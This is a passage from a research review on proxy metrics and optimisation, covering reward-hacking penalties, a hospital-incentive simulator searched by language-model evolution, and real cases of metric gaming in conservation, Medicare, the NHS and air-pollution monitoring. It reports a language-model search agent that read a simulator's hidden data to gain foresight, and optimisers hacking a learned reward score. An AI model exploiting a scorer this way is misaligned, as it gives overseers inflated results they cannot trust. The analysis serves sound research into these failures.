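In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 21%, and penalising unusual actions achieved almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the best policies in this simulator are very different from the ones governments used, so a penalty that keeps the program close to what governments did also keeps it away from the best policies.

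The penalty's strength also matters. The results above use the strength that worked best, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward, as a planner could not. Their appendix reports results for other strengths, and the next table shows these for one type of penalty, the chi-squared distance between the situations and actions of the two policies.

| Strength of penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
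|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the best | −54.35 | Not tested | −93.3 |
| Half of the best | −1.35 | −27.16 | −55.2 |
| Best | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.5 |
| 2.5 times the best | −1.38 | −11.65 | −50.9 |
| Five times the best | −1.85 | −12.02 | −113.3 |
| Reference policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

In the traffic and pandemic experiments, a penalty that is too strong loses some of the possible improvement, while one that is too weak lets the failure return. The failure can return abruptly. In traffic, at half the best strength, the median run was still good, but the spread between runs was so large that at least one must have failed badly. In these two cases, a planner unsure of the right strength would do better to err towards a strong penalty.

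Glucose is an exception, because the strongest penalty gave a worse result than the reference policy. In theory, a very strong penalty should return the program to the reference behaviour. The neural network only estimates the distance between the policies, and errors in that estimate may matter more when the penalty is large. Laidlaw and colleagues do not test this.

Laidlaw and colleagues also ran an experiment on language models, using a small learned score as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the "true" reward. They left out the comparison with training on the true reward because they found that enough optimisation could hack the larger score too. The larger score was good enough to judge the other policies in the experiment, but it still only approximated what people wanted from the answers.

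### Care teams that respond to the rules

The drivers and patients in these simulators do not change their behaviour in response to how they are scored, though a hospital's staff might. The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and co-workers published in 2022, is an earlier model of such responses. It simulates a small economy in which workers earn income and a planner sets taxes. Both the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, so the workers can discover ways to avoid tax that nobody programmed.

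Medi-Sim, the hospital simulator from May 2026, gives up some of that freedom to make the rules easier to inspect. Wang and colleagues object that the AI Economist's planner is a neural network, whose tax rules nobody can audit line by line. In Medi-Sim, the administrator's rules are short lines of readable code. The care teams follow formulas that let them respond in five ways:

- coding, where they may up-code a patient's case to raise the payment
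- selection, where they accept some types of patient more readily than others
- delay, where they leave costly patients waiting
- effort, where they give more or less intensive treatment
- triage, where they decide whether to accept, defer or reject each patient and whether to request a scarce bed.

The formulas approximate what would benefit team $j$, whose interests Wang and colleagues write as

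$$U_j = \alpha\,(\text{revenue}_j - \text{cost}_j) + \beta H_j + \theta\,\text{bonus}_j - \nu\,(\text{overload}_j)^2.$$

Here $H_j$ is the true health that the team's treatment produces. The settings $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$ determine how much the team cares about money, health and bonuses, respectively, and $\nu$ sets how much it dislikes working beyond its capacity. The administrator controls $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is a generous assumption because a real administrator who could reward true health directly would have much less need for a performance score.

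Medi-Sim calculates that score as

$$\text{score}_j = w_H\,\text{health}_j - w_W\,\text{waiting}_j - w_{\text{rej}}\,\text{rejections}_j - w_C\,\text{cost}_j,$$

with default weights of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Every term is something a hospital might reasonably want to track, and the health term even uses true health. The score can still favour worse care. Suppose one team produces health of 1.00 at a cost of 12, and another produces 0.95 at a cost of 9 by choosing easier patients. If they are equal in other respects, their scores are −2.60 and −1.75, so the second team wins.

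A version of this problem probably affects the simulation itself. Across all incentive settings, average health stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, while average cost ranged from 8.2 to 16.4. If costs enter the score in those units, differences in cost would far outweigh differences in health.

### What incentives, bonuses and audits changed

Wang and colleagues ran the simulator at 121 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They averaged 30 runs of 200 periods for each combination. The table gives four representative combinations.

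| Setting | $\alpha$ (money) | $\beta$ (health) | Complex cases rejected | Simple cases rejected | Up-coding | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low incentive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.2% | 30.1% | 1.4% | 23 |
| Profit-driven | 0.8 | 0.2 | 18.2% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 5,452 |
| Quality-driven | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 15 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.7% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 3,487 |

No setting is best on every measure. When teams care mainly about health, they accept nearly every patient but leave the hospital with almost no money, because they keep paying for extra effort that hardly improves patients' health. When they care mainly about money, they pick simple cases and up-code.

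In the balanced setting, teams deferred 29% of complex patients but only 1% of simple ones. The correlation between measured score and true health was −0.659, so higher-scoring teams tended to produce less health. The score would not count as a proxy here under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires a positive correlation.

Wang and colleagues present this as a hidden danger of balanced incentives, but their appendix shows that the score was poor at almost every setting and that the balanced one was not the worst. The correlation was even lower, at −0.80, when teams gave health no weight and money a little ($\alpha = 0.2$). It became positive only when health had a high weight, and never exceeded 0.24. The correlation also does not measure how much health is at stake, which seems to be little in this model.

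Bonuses made the correlation worse. Medi-Sim divides a fixed pool among the teams, giving team $j$ a share proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\text{score}_j}$. With only two teams and the default $\kappa$ of 2, a lead of 0.5 points would earn the leader 73% of the pool. In the balanced setting, raising the pool from 0 to 15 moved the correlation from −0.447 to −0.839, although the smallest nonzero pool improved it slightly.

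Teams that had fallen behind in the competition accepted simple patients more readily than complex ones. Bonuses could plausibly worsen a poor score in this way, although the score was misleading even without them.

Allocating hospital beds by score could also send them to the wrong teams. Wang and colleagues made some beds movable between teams and assigned them to teams with high scores. As the number of these flexible beds rose from zero to four, with the total number of beds unchanged, the measure of average waiting rose from 1.88 to 2.23. The beds were going to teams that pursued bonuses rather than those with the longest queues. When the performance score no longer guided the allocation, waiting was the same with four flexible beds as with none.

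Raising the chance of an audit from 0 to 50% cut up-coding in the balanced setting from 63.6% to 0.1%, but more than doubled the selection of simple patients. Wang and colleagues call this pressure migration. The teams still had an incentive to increase their margins, so when up-coding became too risky they relied more on choosing profitable patients.

Whether the audits were worthwhile depends on how one compares the harms. Up-coding mainly costs whoever pays the bill, while selection leaves some patients unable to get treatment. An evaluator that counted only billing errors would score the strictest audit as an almost complete success.

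Wang and colleagues checked that Medi-Sim reproduces the direction of nine known findings about hospital incentives and operations. The check helps catch mistakes in the code, but it is weak evidence that the simulator would predict anything new, because the five responses available to its teams come from the same literature as the findings. The teams also cannot respond in any other way, so an audit that pushed real staff towards some other behaviour would look better in the simulator than it is.

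### Testing the headline result

In the last set of experiments, the language model's search maximised a score that Wang and colleagues call fitness:

$$\text{fitness} = \text{average return} - 0.06\,V - 0.25 \times \text{variance of return}.$$

The safety penalty $V$ adds up unsafe waiting, long deferral of complex patients, up-coding, rejection of patients and insolvency. In the mixed version, the return gives equal weight to reputation and to a tenth of the logarithm of the hospital's funds. The profit search did not penalise safety violations.

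The table shows results on random seeds that the search had not used. Fitness figures are comparable only within the same objective.

| Objective | Rules | Fitness | Waiting | Rejected | Up-coding | Funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit-seeking starting program | 121.846 | 1.784 | 6.8% | 75.8% | 7,288 |
| Profit | After search | 122.046 | 1.786 | 6.8% | 80.7% | 7,354 |
| Mixed | Profit-seeking starting program | 13.580 | 1.784 | 6.8% | 75.8% | 7,288 |
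| Mixed | Best starting program | 13.607 | 1.674 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 5,446 |
| Mixed | After search | 13.876 | 1.727 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 5,481 |

The profit search increased funds by less than 1%, while up-coding rose by about five percentage points. The starting program already did most of the up-coding.

The paper's headline claim, stated in its abstract, is that the program found by the mixed search eliminates up-coding, halves rejection and keeps most of the funds of the profit-oriented baseline. This is true relative to that baseline, but the search started from a library of nine programs, and the best of them already had no up-coding and almost the same funds. Compared with that program, the search mainly lowered rejection, from 5.8% to 3.3%, and made waiting slightly worse.

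Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much depended on the library. When they supplied only a neutral starting program, with a fitness of 13.545, the best program the search produced from it reached only 13.351. They call the result a feasibility demonstration, which is a fairer description than the one in the abstract. The appendix describes the selected starting program, with the same fitness of 13.607, as an "aggressive-coding" policy, which is hard to reconcile with its zero up-coding.

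The difference in fitness also depends heavily on the weights in the formula. The total violation score fell from 8.170 for the profit-seeking program to 3.002 after the search. If this total is the $V$ in the formula, the improvement adds about 0.31 points, slightly more than the difference in fitness between the two programs. Without the safety penalty, the profit-seeking program would have scored about as well. The logarithm also limits the effect of money, since losing a quarter of the funds lowers the score by only about 0.014 points per period.

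A larger problem appears in the appendices. The care teams' formulas were fixed in the incentive, bonus and audit experiments, but the search could edit 11 administrative settings and five expressions that govern the teams' behaviour. These five cover treatment effort, accepting patients, deferring them, requesting beds and choosing billing codes.

The winning program uses this freedom to subtract 100 from the hospital coder's score for any billing code that overstates a patient's complexity by more than 0.20. The other terms in the coder's formula have coefficients of 1 or less, so the coder will practically never choose such a code. Wang and colleagues say this penalty drives up-coding to exactly zero.

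An administrator can audit coders, fine them or change their bonus, but can't rewrite how strongly they object to cheating. Wang and colleagues regard these edits as adjusting the teams' responses within the same general model, but the result does not show that the new hospital rules would eliminate up-coding by staff who remained free to respond to them.

The fall in rejection may be more meaningful, because an administrator could make the same changes as the winning program, which more than doubles the default weight of rejections in the performance score and offers smaller bonuses. But Wang and colleagues did not run the search with the teams' formulas locked, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain.

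A longer search of 300 rounds gives another reason to look beyond total fitness. It began with a neutral program that rejected 2.2% of patients and ended with one that rejected 4.9%. Average waiting fell from 1.797 to 1.602, and the gap in deliberate delay between complex and simple patients narrowed. Fitness rose from 13.735 to 13.850 because, under the penalty weights, these improvements more than offset the extra rejections.

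### What evolutionary search improves

Medi-Sim's search runs on OpenEvolve, one of four systems that *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail. The paper's dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 searches of 100 rounds each, covering six mathematical problems and ten programming contests. None of these concerns public policy, but the searches use the same propose-and-score loop, and their full records show what can make a score rise.

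Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every change the search made to a program, and checked a sample of 200 labels against a person's. The most common change was tuning a constant, such as a threshold or the number of repetitions. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score, but the search made them less often.

They then tested how much ordinary tuning could achieve without a language model. They took programs from the middle of the searches and adjusted only their constants, using a standard method that tried 24 settings. Tuning matched or beat the best score from the entire original search for 13 of the 15 programs compared. In one geometry problem, the original search reached 0.521, and tuning a program from partway through it reached 0.886.

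The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the language model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. Most of the remaining effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program, which was usually only four to six steps from the starting one. Similarly, Medi-Sim's 300-round search found only three improvements, in rounds 198, 213 and 273.

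People running a policy search can easily mistake a better-tuned rule for a new idea. Better thresholds for traffic lights might still be useful to a city, but the right thresholds depend on the simulator's details, such as how fast its cars accelerate, and those details may be wrong. The number of rounds is also a poor measure of optimisation pressure if 24 well-chosen trials can do as much as the rest of a long search.

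In the programming contests, each program received a public score during the search, and Pelleriti and colleagues later re-scored the best programs on the contests' private tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems tested, meaning that gains in the public score did not carry over to the private one. On one problem, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points on the private test, while those of another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though their public score had risen.

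That comparison covers only 30 pairs of searches and problems, so it can't establish a general failure rate. It also tests a fairly small gap between proxy and goal, because the public and private tests come from the same contest, while a policy simulator and a real hospital differ much more.

### A leak in a scoring program

A search can also raise its score by exploiting the program that calculates it, as Georgiev and colleagues found with mathematical problems. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) describes a case involving a simulator, in which the task was to write a rule for running computing jobs cheaply before a deadline. At each step, the rule could use cheap machines that might become unavailable, pay more for reliable ones or wait. The score was the negative of the cost in dollars.

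Borthwick and colleagues tested three search systems, including an adaptation of Autoresearch, in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the changes that help. During development, this system found that its program could read the simulator's internal record of when cheap machines would be available, which gave the resulting rule perfect foresight that no real scheduler could have. Borthwick and colleagues redesigned the task to block access to that information. The other two systems had not found the leak in more than 20 preliminary runs, so finding no exploit with one optimiser does not prove that an evaluator is safe with another.

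The leaking rule scored −85.4, compared with −87.6 for the best legitimate rule in the final experiments and −96.5 for the simple starting rule. Borthwick and colleagues call the leaking score far better than any legitimate one, but it is only about 2.5% better than the eventual best. Someone looking only at the scores could easily have mistaken the leaking rule for another improvement. A similar leak in a traffic simulator could produce a signal plan that responds to cars before they arrive. The plan would keep its advantage on every new set of simulated trips but lose it once the city installed it.

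## Records of real policies steered by a metric

Real governments, hospitals and regulators can respond to a score in many more ways than Medi-Sim's care teams, and some have worked under numerical targets for decades. Learning from them is difficult because it requires establishing what they would have done without the targets. The best studies use a comparison, such as a neighbouring country without the target, a price that hardly changed, or a day when nobody was measuring.

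### Protected areas and cheap land

In 2010, the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed Aichi Target 11, which called for protecting 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020. It also asked for the protected areas to be well connected, ecologically representative and effectively managed, but the percentages were much easier to count. In *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, Barnes, Glew and colleagues argue that governments came to treat the percentages as the whole target. At least 40% of countries had reached 17% on land, yet over a decade the protected areas' coverage of different ecosystems had improved no more than if they had been placed at random.

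A percentage target favours land that is cheap to protect, which is often land that nobody was about to clear. If $A$ is the area protected, $p_0$ the share of its habitat that would disappear without protection and $p_1$ the share that disappears anyway, then

$$\text{habitat saved} = A\,(p_0 - p_1).$$

Coverage measures only $A$. Suppose a government can spend £1 million protecting either 1,000 square kilometres of remote mountains, where farmers would otherwise clear 2% of the habitat, or 100 square kilometres of lowland forest, where they would clear 60%. If protection stops all clearing, the mountains add ten times as much coverage but save only 20 square kilometres of habitat, while the lowland saves 60. A government acting in good faith can still mistakenly choose the mountains because of their coverage alone, and an integer program that minimises cost subject to 30% coverage would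 choose them too.

Barnes and colleagues list other ways to raise coverage without helping wildlife. Governments can declare "paper parks" with no staff, or spread a fixed budget over more land. They can also stop once they pass the threshold, even if the next park would be the most valuable. Barnes and colleagues argue from incentives and do not estimate how often governments do these things because of the target.

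Matching gives better evidence about what protection achieves, and Pressey, Weeks and Gurney explain and recommend it in *From displacement activities to evidence-informed decisions in conservation*. Researchers pair each protected site with an unprotected one that has similar slope, distance from markets and habitat. They then use what happens at the unprotected site to estimate what would have happened at the protected one without protection. Comparing a park with the land just outside it is less reliable, because park boundaries often follow breaks in slope or soil, and the land outside may be much more attractive to farmers.

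One matching study that Pressey and colleagues cite estimated that about 91% of the forest in Costa Rica's protected areas would have survived 37 years without protection. Another estimated that protection in the Brazilian state of Acre made a difference to at most 1% of the protected area over five years. Protection seems to have saved some forest in Costa Rica, but far less than the area protected. These estimates are incomplete, since satellite images can miss damage beneath the canopy and loggers may move elsewhere.

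The Costa Rican study appeared in 2008, two years before Target 11, so the target can't have caused the pattern the study found. Governments already preferred remote land, and a coverage target gives them credit for continuing. Pressey and colleagues also cite regional research in which regions with a larger percentage of protected land had a stronger bias away from the landscapes most in need. Pursuing area may worsen the bias, or it may just be easier to protect more land in regions where a lot of it is unwanted. In *The mismeasure of conservation* (2021), Pressey and other co-authors argued more broadly that conservation policy measures its means, such as area, when it should measure impact.

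### Progress towards 30% by 2030

In 2022 governments replaced Target 11 with Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which raises the coverage goal to 30% of both land and sea by 2030. Target 3 repeats the call for well-connected systems and adds that countries must conserve areas effectively as well as manage them. By August 2026, official coverage was 18.45% of land and inland waters and 10.03% of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*. These figures include "other effective area-based conservation measures", places that conserve nature without being formal protected areas.

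Protected Planet (2024) reported that 8.52% of the world's land was both protected and connected, up from 7.84% in its previous report. Coverage at the time was 17.58%, so a little under half of the protected land counted as connected. The 8.52% figure comes from ProtConn, one of several indicators that give very different impressions of the same network.

| Indicator | What it measures | Global result |
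|---|---|---|
| ProtConn | Share of all land that is protected and reachable from other protected land | 8.52% |
| ProNet | Share of protected and conserved areas linked to another within 10 km | 28.9% |
| PARC-connectedness | Average connection from protected land to other protected land or intact vegetation, from 0 to 1 | 0.71 |

All three are structural indices, but they measure different things, so a government could accurately report either 0.71 or 8.52%. A planner told to raise PARC-connectedness could keep unprotected vegetation intact, but one told to raise ProtConn would need to add protected land or improve links within the protected network.

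Coverage can also rise when nothing has changed on the land itself. FIU News' *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation* (2026) describes research that added areas missing from the official databases, many of them managed by Indigenous communities, private landowners or local organisations. The total came to nearly 27% of land, yet 51 of 173 ecological regions still had less than 10% protected. Recognising those areas may be fair to the people who look after them, but a higher total would not mean that more habitat was safe. At sea, *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026), from the campaign coalition Together for the Ocean, puts effective protection at 3.5% of the ocean, about a third of the area that governments have designated.

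The UN published its first global assessment of the new framework in October 2026. According to Dwyer's (2026) summary in *COP17*, key indicators put the world 25% of the way to Target 3 and 0% of the way to the separate target of halting human-caused extinctions. Extinction risk also depends on hunting, pollution, climate and invasive species, and responds slowly, so this contrast does not show that protected areas fail. National targets are also "less well-aligned" with the qualitative parts of Target 3. Barnes and colleagues would expect this if governments concentrate on what they can count, though quality is also harder to write into a target.

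Governments are not pursuing the percentage very hard either. Their current pledges fall well short of 30%, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). The pressure to optimise coverage is therefore weaker than the attention it receives might suggest, and much weaker than the financial pressure on a hospital.

### Medicare's prices and hospital coding

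Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals a fixed price for each admission, set by the diagnosis group the hospital records. Many of these groups come in pairs, with a higher price for patients who have complications. The recorded group is a proxy for how much care the patient needs.

Until 1988, Medicare put patients aged 70 and over in the higher-priced group whether or not they had complications. It then dropped the age rule. The patients who still qualified for that group were sicker on average, so Medicare raised its price and lowered the price of the other group. The price gap widened a lot for some diagnoses and only a little for others. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005), the economist Leemore Dafny used those differences as a natural experiment. Prices changed by a large amount for 43% of Medicare admissions.

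Dafny found that the share of patients recorded as having complications rose most where the price gap had widened most, and that this effect was stronger in for-profit hospitals. She estimated Medicare's extra payments at $330–425 million a year. She found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or treated them more intensively.

Some of the new codes may have been accurate, since before 1988 a hospital gained nothing by recording complications in a patient over 69. But more careful record-keeping alone would not explain why the increase was larger for diagnoses with a larger price gap. This pattern is strong evidence that hospitals responded strategically.

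### Waiting-time targets in England

From 2001 the English government gave National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and ambulance services, ratings of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of failing trusts could lose their jobs, so critics called the regime "targets and terror".

In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood gathered evidence on hospital and ambulance targets from auditors, inspectors and a parliamentary inquiry. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by spring 2004. But some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entry. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about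 a third had altered recorded times to meet the limit.

At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. For those patients the policy defeated its own purpose, which is worse than exaggerating a gain. Bevan and Hood's evidence is mostly individual cases, and they acknowledged that nobody had audited the data well enough to know how much of the overall improvement was real.

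Carol Propper and colleagues addressed that question by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the regime. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) found that the share of patients waiting more than 6, 9 or 12 months for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. Both published and unpublished data showed this, though the size of the effect differed. Their follow-up, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), added data on individual English hospitals and found no apparent decline in other aspects of care. That is reassuring about the average hospital, but averages could easily miss a problem affecting as few people as the 25 patients in Bristol.

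The comparison is valid only if waiting times in England and Scotland would otherwise have moved in parallel. Both countries were increasing health spending quickly, so money alone is a less likely explanation.

A later study of the four-hour target, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, measured mortality, which is much closer to the true objective. Many patients left emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. The researchers estimated when patients would have left without that bunching, and used the estimate to work out which patients the target had affected. Those patients waited about 19 minutes less, and their mortality was 14% lower. Doctors also admitted more of them to hospital, partly to meet the limit, so the target apparently saved lives even though it distorted medical decisions.

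One reason for this success may be that waiting is itself bad for patients who are in pain or at risk of getting worse. A shorter wait is part of what patients want, whereas a larger protected area is valuable only if it changes what happens to the habitat.

### Air pollution when nobody is measuring

Under the US Clean Air Act, areas whose monitors record too much pollution face costly restrictions. Many monitors for fine particles sampled only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA published in advance, so a polluter or a local official could know which days would count.

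In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou tested whether anyone acted on this knowledge. He used satellite data, which also cover unmonitored days. Near the monitors, particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. Weather does not follow a six-day cycle, and the schedule rotates through the days of the week, so neither storms nor weekend traffic can explain the difference.

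The gap was wider when pollution was high and the area risked breaking the standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests officials helped coordinate the reductions. Zou's evidence suggests the gap came from cleaner air on monitored days rather than dirtier air on other days. If so, the true objective improved, but by much less than the score. A 1.6% reduction on one day in six lowers average pollution by less than 0.3%, while the monitor records the full 1.6%.

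Local agencies can also influence the readings because they propose where monitors go. In *Do Regulators Strategically Avoid Pollution Hotspots when Siting Monitors?* (2018), Corbett Grainger, Andrew Schreiber and Wonjun Chang compared new monitor sites with satellite estimates of pollution in the surrounding area, and found evidence that regulators in counties meeting the standard avoided the most polluted places. This is weaker evidence of motive than Zou's, since an agency may have other reasons to avoid a hotspot, such as access to land or a wish to represent a whole neighbourhood. But the result matters to anyone who designs a sensor network from past readings, because those readings may come from sites chosen for their clean air.

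*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for monitors that stopped sampling when local governments expected bad air. It tested more than 1,300 monitors, using the governments' pollution alerts as a record of what they expected, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Gaps like these bias any reconstruction error that planners calculate from the monitors alone, because planners cannot measure the error on days with no readings.

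### What these records leave out

Dafny, Propper and Zou could make causal claims because price changes, borders and sampling schedules gave them comparisons. Coverage targets offer no similar comparison at a global scale, because almost every government adopted the target at once through the biodiversity convention, which has 196 parties. Matching can estimate what a park achieved, but it can't show where governments would have put parks without a percentage target.

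Counting these cases would not show how often metrics fail, because patients losing their sight prompts an inquiry, while a target that works may never attract a researcher. Economists also tend to study policies with a convenient cut-off or schedule, and those features often make gaming possible. A score without a published threshold might be harder to exploit, or its failures might just be harder to detect.

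None of these policies came from an automated search. Officials wrote a few rules, and the pressure on the metrics came from people who had money, jobs or legal penalties at stake and years to adapt. A program that compares a million habitat maps puts a different kind of pressure on a metric, before anyone has reacted to the policy. It cannot falsify an ambulance log, but it can find within minutes the cheapest land that meets a coverage target. The people living under the chosen plan may then respond in ways the program did not model.

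## Value judgements in the proxy and in the planner's constraints

Whoever chooses a 17% coverage target, a 3% discount rate or a 10% significance level is deciding how much one outcome matters compared with another, or which kind of mistake is worse, even though these look like technical settings. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether analysts have to make these judgements themselves or can pass them to someone with a better claim to make them.

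### How sure is sure enough

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Most people would want much stronger evidence before accepting that the drug was safe.

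Decision theory makes this precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a hypothesis is true, $a$ the harm from accepting it if it is false, and $b$ the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it costs $(1-p)a$ on average and rejecting it costs $pb$, so accepting is better when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for the buckles, any probability above 0.5 is enough. If passing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the probability must exceed 0.999. Laboratory tests help estimate $p$, but how bad each mistake would be is partly an ethical question.

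Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that this risk arises long before scientists reach a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They dosed rats for two years and looked for tumours, and regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats' livers when setting dioxin limits.

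Pathologists have examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study at least three times and reported different numbers of tumours. In a 1990 review requested by the paper industry, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote, and the review led Maine to relax its rules. Dioxin looks safer if pathologists treat every borderline growth as harmless, and more dangerous if they treat every one as cancer. Pathologists who don't know which rats received dioxin would normally spread such errors evenly, but at the higher doses they could see other liver damage on the slides, which could reveal which rats had been dosed.

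Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, but there were only 50 of them. If that dose caused tumours in 1% of rats, there would be about a 60% chance that it caused none in a group of 50. Among a million people, the same rate would mean 10,000 cases. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed there wasn't, such as the United States. Douglas considers both assumptions plausible, and argues that scientists choosing between them should weigh harm to public health against the cost of unnecessary regulation.

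She does not let values replace evidence, because wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. Values affect how much evidence is enough, and they matter less when there is little doubt.

Habitat researchers face the same choice. The Dutch study of six connectivity metrics used a 10% significance level, at which a metric with no effect would appear to have one about one time in ten. A 5% level would halve those false alarms but miss more real effects. A planner who would rather waste money on a few useless corridors than lose a population of newts has a reason to prefer 10%.

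### Measures that contain a value judgement

Other value judgements enter through the definition of what researchers measure. Researchers can test whether long commutes reduce well-being by comparing people with long and short commutes, but they first need to define well-being. Any definition depends on a judgement about what makes a life go well, and better data on commuting would not remove that judgement. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls such hypotheses "mixed claims", meaning causal or statistical claims in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement.

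The choice of definition can change the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their day-to-day emotions. On that evidence, a government would reach different conclusions about economic growth depending on which of the two it measured. (In 2023 Kahneman and two other co-authors revised the finding. For most people, emotional well-being did keep rising with income.)

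Connectivity indices contain a similar judgement, since the best purchase in the corridor example depended on which species the planner assumed.

Alexandrova sees two main dangers. Researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they have taken a view at all. One of her examples of the second danger is a UK Treasury economist's remark that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

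She would first state the value assumptions openly and check whether the result holds under rival ones. If it does not, she recommends consulting the people affected, together with researchers and officials. Her model for this is the UK Office for National Statistics, which published possible measures of national well-being between 2010 and 2012 and asked the public what was missing. The office settled the experts' disagreements largely by including as many measures as practical, from life satisfaction to life expectancy. That works for a published list of indicators, but a search program needs a single number, so somebody would still have to decide how many years of life expectancy are worth a point of satisfaction.

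### Leaving values to elected bodies

Because the analysts who build policy models are unelected, many people think they should only work out what each policy would do and let elected bodies decide which results they want. This view has democratic appeal, since an analyst who quietly counts farmers' losses at half their value has made a decision that voters can neither see nor reverse.

Jeffrey (1956) proposed that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. A toxicologist could then report a 2% chance that a drug is poisonous, and the regulator would decide whether 2% is too high. MacGillivray (2019) defends a similar separation of evidence from values in risk assessment. On this view, analysts should aim only for accuracy when they weigh evidence, estimate parameters and choose models, and should deal with values openly in a separate decision analysis.

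Alexandrova discusses an approach to contested definitions, based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Researchers could make conditional statements, such as "if well-being means satisfaction with life, then long commutes reduce it", and establish them without endorsing the definition.

Rudner had already answered Jeffrey's proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must still decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. This reply is correct but proves less than it seems to, because scientists can report a range when they are unsure, and mistaking 2% for 3% usually does less harm than declaring a dangerous drug safe.

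Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion on practical grounds, including the form in which advisers have to report. For example, an adviser who must label a risk "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide where a doubtful case belongs, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to MacGillivray that no formal method can resolve some of the trade-offs in research.

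Conditional statements have a different problem because there are too many definitions of well-being to test, and choosing a few already requires judging which are plausible. Alexandrova adds that value questions recur throughout a study, for instance when a researcher decides which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Researchers may also know things that should inform the answer. For example, developmental psychologists value secure attachment partly because they have studied what happens to children in institutions.

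Automated search makes the division even harder, because the program cannot rank even two designs until someone gives it a score. Analysts could run a separate search for each set of values and let a council choose among the resulting plans. This would work well for one or two disputed weights. With ten open choices and three options for each, it would take 59,049 searches, so analysts would have to shortlist the options and would probably leave many of the other choices at the software's default settings. A council can still make the most important choices, but only if analysts identify them before the search begins.

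### What a score has to settle

A score needs an answer to each of these questions, even if nobody discusses them.

| Choice | Habitat plan | Pollution sensors |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Habitat area, movement between patches or long-term survival | Average error, missed peaks or missed warnings |
| For whom? | Newts, birds, farmers or visitors | Each square kilometre, each resident or the people most at risk |
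| With what weights? | How much a rare butterfly colony matters compared with a newt population | How much worse a missed smoke warning is than a false alarm |
| Over what period? | Next spring or the next century | This winter or the next 20 years |

Leaving something out of the score gives it a weight of zero. Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on the units. In a score that adds waiting time to cost, a weight of 1 on waiting matters 60 times as much if the program measures it in minutes instead of hours.

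### Discounting the future

The last row of the table has the largest effect on policies whose results take decades to arrive. Governments usually discount such results, which means counting a gain or loss for less the later it happens. At an annual rate $r$, a loss $L$ in $t$ years has a present value of

$$\frac{L}{(1+r)^t}.$$

A loss of 1,000 a century from now is worth 138 today at a discount rate of 2%, and 52 at 3%. The extra percentage point reduces the loss's weight by more than half.

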